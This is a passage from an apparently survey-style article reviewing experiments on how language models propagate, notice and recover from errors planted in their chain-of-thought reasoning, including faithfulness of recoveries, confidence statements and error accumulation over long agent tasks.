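Comparing the alterations shows that the injected errors had an effect. When the alteration contradicted a premise, only 8.5% of MMLU continuations went wrong. If the five alterations were applied to similar questions, at most roughly 8.5% would have gone wrong without any alteration, and confidently asserting a wrong answer added at least 22 points. On BBH, even the mildest alteration gives an error rate of 32.4%. Subtracting the mildest alteration's rate from the average leaves 13.8 points on MMLU and 8.5 on BBH. These are minimum effects, since contradicting a premise may itself cause errors on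 BBH, so they don't show whether errors propagate more on BBH than on MMLU.

Arithmetic provides better evidence that difficulty matters. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations, compared with 18.6% for false claims in words. By the same reasoning, the altered numbers added at least 46 points, whereas on GSM8K they can't have added more than 3.9. The software compares the arithmetic answers directly as whole numbers, so stray letters can't have affected the scoring.

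The same figures show that the type of error matters too. In Jia and Mu's regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. But the hardest of the four difficulty levels is multistep arithmetic with altered numbers only, so the regression attributes the whole jump to difficulty. Switching from words to numbers made a difference of 46 points on that task but less than 3 on GSM8K.

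They repeated the main experiment with two other small models. Propagation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. They attribute these lower rates to reasoning training. However, they altered the DeepSeek model's steps after its thinking block had ended. If the thinking stayed in the context, the model could have read the right answer there.

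### When harmless edits do harm

Von Recum and colleagues included harmless edits as well as misleading ones and noise. They took problems that nine open-weight reasoning models had all solved and changed each model's reasoning at five points. Misleading edits added errors such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while noise edits added text such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. For the harmless edits, another model continued the reasoning for one step or paraphrased everything up to that point. After each edit, the tested model continued the reasoning eight times, and it passed if at least five of the answers were right.

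The models passed nearly all the tests, including those with planted errors. But paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy, even though it preserved the content. The paraphrased reasoning contained fewer expressions of doubt like "wait" or "let me check", and the researchers think such phrases help a model recover. So a planted error could lower accuracy through its style alone if it replaces a sentence in which the model was about to check itself. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their model typically wrote about four sentences, which leaves little room to reconsider.

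### Wrong sums and other alterations

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran the clean-prefix control in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, with and without an alteration, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration. The partial solutions came from the dataset, not from the models. The table shows averages over the models.

| Alteration | Right after the original | Right after the alteration | Drop in points |
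|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 96.4% | 78.4% | 18.0 |
| Change of units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |
| Wrong sum attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra details | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.4 |

Not all of these alterations are errors. One altered solution says that 8 × 30 minutes is 14,400 seconds, which is true. If a model then answers in seconds when the question asked for hours, it has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't come from a false premise. The extra details look harmless partly because the printed examples already contain the complete solution, including the final answer. The wrong sum is the alteration most similar to the 92 in the pens problem.

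Injecting a wrong sum reduced accuracy most in the small models. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. With 100 problems, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The control matters more for models that often fail even on correct solutions. Ministral 3B failed on 78% of the altered solutions but also on 20% of the correct ones, so the wrong sums account for 58 percentage points of its failure rate.

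An injected error can lead to a wrong answer in different ways, which a score based on the final answer doesn't distinguish. After "42 + 14 = 54", GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, a clear case of propagation. Ministral 8B was given a problem about somebody who does 30 squats and adds 5 each day. The partial solution correctly reaches 45, then adds that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model never used the 4. It reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grows by 5, and answered 60. From the unaltered solution, it had answered 45. The false claim apparently caused the wrong answer without serving as a premise for it, so this is closer to snowballing than to propagation.

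The distinction between bypass and correction is also unclear here. Given "40 − 7 = $89", Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then also used 33 without identifying the mistake.

### Early and late errors

Researchers often report that early errors do the most harm. In Jia and Mu's experiments, propagation fell from 33.5% when the altered step came a quarter of the way through to 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. An early error leaves more steps that can use it, but also more in which the model can make an unrelated mistake, so even a harmless edit might produce the same decline. Von Recum and colleagues found that edits generally did more damage when they came early.

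Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about position in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, where they argue that the first step of a long chain of thought matters most. In their main experiment, they took a model's correct final write-up of a competition problem, removed sentences that announced the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain of thought. In the incorrect version, they changed the answer where it still appeared by 1 or 10. One solution, for example, ended with 100 + 13 = 103 instead of 113. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

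| Model | Right after the correct version | Right after the incorrect version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |

Qwen3-8B failed 63% of the time after the incorrect version, which on its own would look like massive propagation. But in the matched control, where it continued from a complete and correct solution, it still failed 28.6% of the time. The word "Alternatively" may have caused some of these failures by prompting the model to try something else.

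The experiment is good evidence that these models often adopt a wrong conclusion already in their reasoning, even when the error is a sum they could easily check. It provides little evidence about the effect of first steps in particular, because the planted text is a whole solution and the team didn't plant the same text later in the reasoning to see whether it would do less harm there.

They also built LaBoR, a 53-question benchmark, from flawed openings that the 7B DeepSeek model had written. For most of the eight open-weight models, accuracy was 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the flawed opening than with the question alone, a difference of about two to six questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 47.2% in both conditions. These losses are small, given that the team kept only openings from which neither of two models had recovered.

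Some of the openings may not contain an error, because they were selected based on the wrong answers that followed them. The paper prints two openings with the mistakes marked. In one, the first supposed mistake is the assumption that each square in a 2 × 2 grid has two shared sides and two unshared ones, which is true. The second supposed mistake is a complaint about unnecessary abstraction.

The position of the cut has a different effect when the whole solution is a failure. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition. The researchers cut each solution at ten equally spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each, with nothing added. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Later cuts do more harm here because they keep more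 of the faulty reasoning. Zhu and colleagues restarted failed solutions only from before the error. This experiment comes close to adding the missing comparison with restarts from after the error, though nobody has marked where the errors are in these solutions.

### Recoveries that the text doesn't explain

A right answer after a planted error doesn't show how the model reached it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) had annotators read every response that recovered from the error and decide whether its text explained the recovery. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of word problems. They also checked each altered solution by hand and dropped any where carrying the error through would still give the right answer.

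In their terms, a recovery is faithful if the model points out the error, redoes the calculation or states the correct value straight after the error. It is unfaithful if the correct value appears later with no visible source. After "12 × 8 = 92", a model that writes "12 × 8 = 96" without comment has recovered faithfully, while one that writes "Giving away 20 leaves 76" has recovered unfaithfully, because it relies on 96 without having stated it. Both responses are silent bypass, so these categories don't match the ones Jia and Mu use.

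The table covers GSM8K. The "copied", "new" and "repeated" errors changed a number by up to 3.

| Model and error | Recovered | Text explains it | Text doesn't explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, number too high by 1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4, too high by 101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, too high by 1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, too high by 101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
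| Llama 3 70B, too high by 1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, too high by 101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4, number copied wrongly | 95.0% | 58.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4, new result calculated wrongly | 78.6% | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4, wrong result repeated | 26.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

All three models recovered more often from the large errors. The team planted small and large errors in the same solutions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size, but they compared adding 1 to a number with roughly doubling it. A doubled number may still look reasonable in a word problem, while a number that is 101 too high usually doesn't.

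The last three rows matter more for persistence. A model can fix a wrongly copied number by looking back at the question, and GPT-4 nearly always recovered from these errors. Fixing a wrong result requires recalculating it, and GPT-4 did that less often. When the wrong result appeared twice before the model took over, recovery fell to 26.4%. Most injection experiments cut the text right after the error, before any later step repeats or uses it. They may therefore test the error when it is easiest to abandon, and underestimate how long it lasts once the model has used it.

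Recovery can also depend on details unrelated to the error. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before the error with random ones, which gave no information about the right answer, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%. Almost all of the increase came from recoveries that the text didn't explain. The team had expected some improvement because they thought a model would be more likely to suspect a mistake in visibly damaged text. A control therefore has to match the altered text in everything except the error, including any scrambled characters.

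In an unexplained recovery, the model reaches the correct answer even though the false 92 is never corrected in its working. The model may have solved the problem without using its written steps, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it without writing that down. To investigate this, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes hiding the question and having the model answer from the altered reasoning alone. If the model gets the right answer only when it can see the question, it is probably solving the problem from scratch.

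## Failing to notice an error and failing to repair it

If a model writes 12 × 8 = 92 and reaches a final answer of 18, the error has persisted, but the text doesn't show why. The model may be unable to tell that 92 is wrong, it may be able to tell but never have checked, or it may have suspected an error but been unable to correct it to 96. Most injection experiments can't distinguish these cases because they score only what the model writes next. To separate them, researchers vary who appears to have written the error, hint that something is wrong, or test noticing and repair in separate prompts.

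### The same error in two roles

In one experiment, a researcher gave each of 14 open-weight models, none in a thinking mode, a question with a wrong solution. In the external version, the user's message contained both. In the internal version, it contained only the question, and the researcher prefilled the wrong solution as the start of the model's own reply.

One problem is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and an Independent can sit round a circular table if each party sits together. The supplied solution counts 5!/2 = 60 orders for each group of five, when there are 5! = 120, and so gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800. A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer.

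The difference between the versions gives the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with internal errors) / (accuracy with external errors)

On grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 89.5% of the time with external errors and 19.0% with internal ones, so its blind spot was 1 − 19.0/89.5, or 78.8%. A value of 0 means the model did equally well with both kinds of error, and a negative value means it did better when the error was in its own reply. The average blind spot over the 14 models was 64.5%.

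The researcher also tried adding the word "Wait" to the end of the internal error. These are average accuracies over the 14 models:

| Questions | External error | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It contains no information about the mistake, so in many of these cases the models were able to reach the right answer but didn't correct the error. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The gap also appears outside mathematics. On puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps, Qwen3-14B scored 99.6% with external errors and 9.6% with internal ones.

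It is less clear that the models trust their own work more than a user's. In the external version, a model writes a new reply, so it can solve the problem from scratch without noticing the mistake. In the internal version of the seating problem, the prefilled text already includes a final answer, where a reply would normally end. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the model tends to stop there, while "Wait" prompts it to continue.

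Some evidence suggests that the role itself matters. The researcher found a direction in the models' internal activations that tracks whether an error is in the user's message or the model's reply, and pushed the activations towards the user's side while the model processed an internal error. On word problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size left it at 1.9%. The push closed only part of the gap, since the model scored 65.2% with external errors. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it presumably works through a different mechanism.

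The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.1% with external errors and 2.0% with internal ones, a blind spot of 88.9%. That is larger than Qwen's 78.8% on word problems, although Llama's accuracy fell by only 16 percentage points and Qwen's fell by 70. The ratio can also improve because accuracy with external errors gets worse. After fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, Llama's blind spot on word problems fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Most of that improvement came from accuracy with internal errors, which rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But accuracy with external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, and without that fall the blind spot would have been 44.3%. It is therefore safer to report both accuracies.

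Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.6% on the word problems with internal errors and 88.9% on those with external errors. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's score across the three sets from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart. Training models on long chains of thought may therefore help partly by making them more likely to check their work.

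### Showing a model its own mistakes

The errors so far were chosen by an experimenter or came from existing data. The researcher also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and put them in a user's message for the same model. The success rates were far lower:

| Model | Source of its errors | Right answer when shown the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | ProcessBench | 6.1% of 198 |
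| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ProcessBench | 6.4% of 172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ProcessBench | 9.9% of 274 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Factual questions | 5.3% of 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual questions | 10.8% of 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics questions | 4.3% of 138 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had scored 57.6% on the harder mathematics when the errors weren't its own. Difficult competition problems explain some of the drop, but leaving out the two hardest parts of ProcessBench raised the rates only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

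These figures of 4.3% to 10.8% are far lower than those from the separate-session checks by Zhang and colleagues, in which models recognised 67% to 94% of their false claims, but the tasks differ. Those checks pointed the model to a single suspect claim, whereas here it has to find the mistake in a whole solution and then get the answer right.

Another difference is that the wrong answers in those checks mostly came before any working, while the ProcessBench errors come from step-by-step solutions. Looking again is less likely to help with the ProcessBench errors, because the model had already done the working and got it wrong.

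The researcher treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model might have that knowledge and still fail this test. But a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck, without the model noticing its error. At rates this low, luck could account for a good part of the successes, so the true share could be below the supposed lower bound.

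### Recognising a bad thought and abandoning it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested detection and recovery with the same text. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding. For each question they prepared stretches of unhelpful reasoning:

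- rambling that says nothing about the question
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- incorrect reasoning about the right question, ending in a wrong answer.

The last kind is the closest to a hallucinated error. In one problem, a polynomial p of degree 5 satisfies p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for every whole number n from 2 to 7, and the model has to find p(8). The incorrect reasoning ends with a statement of satisfaction with the answer 1/9, but the correct answer is 3/56. These errors are natural, but they come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model rather than the tested model.

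To test identification, Yang and colleagues showed a model the question and the reasoning, told it not to solve the question, and asked whether the reasoning was useful. To test recovery, they put the reasoning inside the model's own thinking block and left the block open, so the model could keep thinking before it answered.

Most of the models were good at identifying rambling, unrelated reasoning and reasoning about an altered question. They were bad at identifying incorrect reasoning, and did worse at this than at solving the questions from scratch. The right verdict in this test was always "no", which could have inflated the score of a model that tended to say "no", but these models tended to say "yes". When Yang and colleagues also tested correct reasoning, the models approved it much more reliably than they rejected incorrect reasoning, so they seem inclined to accept any reasoning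 that addresses the right question.

The models were worse at recovering from injected reasoning than at identifying it. Every kind of injected reasoning lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. The gap between identification and recovery was largest for unrelated reasoning, which the large models identified almost perfectly but often followed. With short openings about an unrelated question, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

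Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures after these short openings. In 28, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only rechecked details of the unrelated reasoning. Counting phrases like "wait" would therefore have made the model seem to check its work carefully.

The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the identification prompt specifies what kind of fault to look for and the recovery test doesn't. Telling models to watch for mistakes in their earlier thoughts should have reduced that difference, but it changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the injected text with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, adding 15 to 34 points for incorrect reasoning and for full-length reasoning about an altered question, and 2 to 13 points for the other kinds of text. Even so, accuracy for the two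 kinds that gained most reached at most about half its normal level.

When the reasoning was incorrect, the models often couldn't detect the error, but the gain of at least 15 points suggests that some of the failures occurred because the models didn't check. The test is also severe, because the injected text is a complete solution that presents its answer as correct, whereas a single wrong number such as 92 leaves the model to work out the rest.

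### Closing the thinking block or extending it

A model that misses an error in its thinking block has a second chance to correct it when it writes its answer. For the experiments in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought and ended it with an arithmetic mistake. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. The planted mistake is 3 + 4 = 6. A 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used the 6 throughout its thinking and concluded that she earns $20. In its answer, however, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave $18.

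The experimenters left the block open after the mistake, added "Wait" to encourage more thinking, or closed it immediately to force an answer. The table shows how often grade-school problems ended with wrong thinking but a right answer.

| Model | Left open | "Wait" added | Closed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 55.1% | 21.8% | 67.3% |
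| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 77.4% | 31.5% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 74.0% | 30.3% | 80.1% |

The paper calls these recovery rates, but they leave out cases where the model fixes the mistake while still thinking. "Wait" lowers them largely because it leads to more repairs inside the thinking block, which is an improvement. When the block was left open, Qwen3-4B fixed 42.7% of the mistakes while thinking and another 20.1% in its answer, for a total of 62.8%. When the block was closed immediately, 80.5% of its answers were right.

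On these easy problems, Qwen3-4B did better when it could not think further. The size of the gain is uncertain, since another run with the block open, in which the software picked tokens partly at random, got 77% of answers right. But the larger DeepSeek models, which fixed fewer than 6% of the mistakes in their thinking, also did about as well with the block closed. One explanation is that further thinking gives the model time to build on the 6. Yee and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 rarely recovered from a wrong result once the text had repeated it. On the harder MATH-500 problems, closing the block made almost no difference to the DeepSeek models.

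These results also mean that experimenters need to say where an error persisted. In 74% of the 32B model's attempts with an open block, the thinking ended with a wrong result but the answer was right. These attempts count as persistent errors if an experimenter scores the thinking, but as recoveries if they score the answer.

### Stated confidence and inserted doubt

Planted errors can't show whether a model notices its own mistakes as it makes them. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, studied this in 2,017 solutions containing natural errors. Four open-weight models solved problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 in numbered steps. After each step, they gave percentages for their confidence in that step and in everything up to that point. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution without seeing the percentages.

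The models were little or no less confident when they went wrong. At the first error, average confidence in the step ranged from 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Confidence in the solution so far fell by at least 10 points at only 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, and at 1.6% or fewer of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell this much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so these drops were a poor warning of error. Theron also compared steps before the first error with steps at the same position in a solution that came at or after the first error. The chance that the model was less confident about the faulty step was between 50.0% and 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

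This doesn't prove that the models missed the error entirely, because they may register doubt internally but be bad at expressing it as a percentage. Theron suggests showing each model its own unfinished solution in a separate prompt and asking it to judge the solution, much as Zhang and colleagues did with single claims, but didn't run that test.

The counts do show how often a solution reached the right answer despite an error:

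| Model | Solutions with an error | Right answer anyway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 34 | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 120 | 17.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 72 | 9.5% |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 5 | 7.6% |

Overall, that is 231 of 2,017, or 11.5%. The figure applies only to problems of medium difficulty, because Theron kept only those that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. This excludes every recovery on problems that a model always solves, where it must recover from any error it makes. It also excludes problems that a model never solves.

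Some of the apparent recoveries could also be mistakes by the judge. In a trial on 100 sound solutions, Claude wrongly reported an error in 3. Qwen reached the right answer in 709 of its attempts, so the same false-alarm rate would account for about 21 of its 34 apparent recoveries. Theron also checked 30 of the judge's labels by hand, but all of them came from solutions with wrong answers, so the check didn't cover any recoveries.

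Next, Theron cut solutions off right after the first wrong step and replaced the model's stated confidence with 95% or 10%. In another version, Theron kept the original percentages and added a sentence saying that the step contained an error. Theron also inserted 95% or 10% after correct steps. The table shows how often the model went on to reach the right answer.

| Where the text stops | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
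|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, "95%" | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Wrong step, "10%" | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Wrong step, text says it is wrong | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| Correct step, "95%" | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Correct step, "10%" | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

Doubt helped all four models after a wrong step and hurt all four after a correct one. This limits what the "Wait" results from the role experiment can show, because a test in which every solution is wrong can't measure the harm doubt does to correct ones.

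The results suggest that low stated confidence prompts models to recheck earlier steps but doesn't help them tell wrong steps from correct ones. Theron added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50%. With a stated confidence of 10%, Llama then showed signs of backtracking in 92.3% of its continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from correct steps. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of both. From wrong steps, Llama's backtracking led to the right answer about a third of the time. From correct steps, the share of right answers fell to 53.4%, compared with 76.2% when the stated confidence was 95%.

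Theron works out how accurate a warning would have to be for this to pay off. Suppose that some outside checker flags steps, and that a share π of its flags are correct. Inserting doubt at each flagged step gains g points when the step is wrong and costs c points when it is right, so it helps on average if

π > c / (g + c)

For Llama without the extra instruction, g is 10.2 and c is 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags would have to be correct. The threshold is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. The models' own confidence can't produce flags this accurate, since it differs little between wrong steps and right ones.

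The paper understates the difficulty of repair when it concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. Even when the text identified the wrong step, the models reached the right answer in at most 43% of continuations. On the problems that Theron selected, ordinary attempts from the beginning succeeded 61% of the time for Qwen, 55% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. A model given the location of the error should be able to restart from that step and do about as well, but all four did considerably worse. The comparison is inexact because failed solutions come disproportionately from the harder problems, but it suggests that the wrong step reduces accuracy even after a warning.

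### Injected errors as stand-ins for natural ones

Models recover much less often from their own errors than from planted ones. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* also reports that in ordinary runs, with no planted mistake, at most 1.9% had wrong thinking followed by a right answer, partly because wrong thinking was uncommon. Among the ordinary runs with wrong thinking, between 0% and 11% reached the right answer, depending on the model and benchmark. When planted mistakes were left in the three DeepSeek models' thinking on grade-school problems, more than half of all runs had wrong thinking followed by a right answer.

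The experiments in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* suggest that differences in how natural and planted errors look are not the full explanation. The researchers trained three small models on four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then cut off new solutions right after an error and checked whether the model announced the mistake and fixed it. Some of these errors were planted, and the others were natural errors from a sister model trained only on correct solutions.

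| Model and task | What the model did | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sudoku | Announced the mistake | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | Announced the mistake | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Announced the mistake | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Fixed it as well | 99% | 40% |

The planted errors closely resembled the models' natural ones. The researchers took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted versions of each erroneous step. For at least 95% of the natural errors, at least one planted version matched exactly. Although the models had trained on errors that resembled their own, they still often failed to notice or repair the natural ones.

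The last two rows separate noticing an error from repairing it more cleanly than any of the other experiments. Qwen announced 78% of the natural multiplication errors but fixed only 40%. When it announced a mistake but didn't fix it, it usually repeated the same wrong step. The 78% may overstate its ability to notice errors, because the researchers didn't penalise models for announcing mistakes that weren't there. A model that had learned to say "Ah! I made a mistake" too readily would also score well.

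Whether a model repairs an error probably depends more on where the error occurs than on what it looks like. Suppose half of a model's steps are easy, with a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with a 90% error rate. An experimenter who plants errors at random will put half of them in easy steps and half in hard ones. If the model redoes each faulty step, it gets 99% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, so it repairs 54.5% of the planted errors. But almost 99% of the model's natural errors are on hard steps, so redoing the steps repairs only 11% of its natural errors. The repair rates would differ this much even if every planted error were identical to a natural one and the model checked everything it wrote.

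The same argument suggests why interventions that help with planted errors can help less on ordinary problems. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism* extracts a direction in the models' activations that it associates with spotting mistakes. Shifting Qwen3-4B's activations along this direction raised its accuracy on grade-school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. On ordinary MATH-500 problems, the same kind of shift changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The models were already scoring about 90% or more, which left little room to improve, but the remaining failures may also be on steps that the models can't do.

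Experimenters plant errors because natural ones are hard to work with. Yang and colleagues considered finding every mistake in the models' own thinking and checking whether the model recovered, but rejected this approach because such points are hard to detect or even define. Theron's method is a workable compromise, since it uses a model's own errors on problems that the model sometimes solves. It depends on a judge that can find the first error, and in a trial on 100 flawed solutions, Claude picked the correct step in 85. In some of the others, the cut would come a step late, after the model had begun to build on its mistake, or a step early, before it had made one.

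## Errors in the record of a long task

An error in a short solution can affect only a few later steps. An AI agent that works through hundreds of steps keeps its earlier outputs in its context, where mistakes can accumulate. But long tasks also fail more often simply because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. To measure the effect of the recorded errors, researchers first have to work out how quickly the success rate would fall without them as tasks get longer.

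### When errors are independent

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it completes t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the length H that the model completes with that probability:

H = ln s / ln p

If accuracy is the same at every step and one error ruins the task, a model that is 99% accurate at each step completes half of its tasks at a length of ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

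In survival analysis, the hazard at step t is the probability of a first error at that step, given none before it. In the pᵗ model, the hazard is always 1 − p, but the success rate still falls to 13% by step 200 when p is 99%. A falling success rate is therefore not evidence that errors cause further errors.

Success on a long task isn't evidence against the formula either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a calculation with 196 dependent calls to outside software as a challenge to this kind of pessimism, but a model with p at 99.65% would complete 196 steps half of the time. The experimenters also raised p by having the model vote among several answers for each operation.

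In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord modeled real agents as having a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person needs. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of only a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

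*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't establish a falling hazard, because each task has only one length and tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that p is 90% in half of the tasks and 99.9% in the other half. Average success falls by 33 points, to 67%, over the first 10 steps and by only 22 more, to 45%, over the next 90, although the hazard is constant in every task. Variation in difficulty distorts the relative risk between claims in long answers for much the same reason.

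Zhao also tested whether p stays the same when a task gets longer. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48, although the first 24 calculations were identical. In a later experiment on the same model, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Earlier errors can't explain the loss, because a run counts as a failure if any of the first 24 numbers is wrong, however many are. Estimating p from short tasks will therefore overstate the model's accuracy on long ones, even if no error affects a later step.

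### Rising error rates, recovery and decisive steps

Self-conditioning means that a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, describe it with a simple recurrence. If q is the error rate after a correct history and c is the strength of the effect, the error rate at step t is roughly

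qₜ ≈ q + c(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁) = q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q at 1% and c at 0.05, the error rate reaches 10.9% at step 50, and the first 50 steps contain 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.5 at a constant 1% error rate. Liu and colleagues offer this formula as an intuition and didn't fit it to data. With these values, it gives an error probability above 1 at step 96.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the 69-step figure, because the model has no errors in its context until it makes its first one. Its chance of a perfect run of t steps is still 0.99ᵗ. The effect appears only after the first error, so a benchmark that stops there can't detect it. If the hazard of a first error rises during a task, the cause must be something else, such as the length of the context or harder steps.

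Recovery raises the chance that the current value is right, but not the chance that the model has never made a mistake. Dziri and colleagues' formula for repeated operations allows a wrong value to become right again. With a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of recovery at each step, the current value is right 84% of the time at step 69 and eventually 83% of the time. The chance that the model has made no mistakes by step 69 is still 50%. Whether the current value is right matters more if the model can undo its mistakes, as with a running total, and whether it has ever made a mistake matters more if it can't, as with emails it has already sent.

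An outside check can also catch errors before they enter the record. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, a checker accepts or rejects each result and the model retries up to R times. If the checker rejects a share ρ of attempts, and a share α of the results it accepts are wrong, the chance of N correct steps is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The task's success rate still follows the pᵗ curve, but with a higher p. Allowing more retries makes the model less likely to run out of attempts, but doesn't correct wrong results that pass the check. With ρ at 50%, α at 0.02% and 12 attempts per step, a 100-step task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time.

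Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that pᵗ treats every token as equally risky. They propose that only k of the n tokens in a text are decisive:

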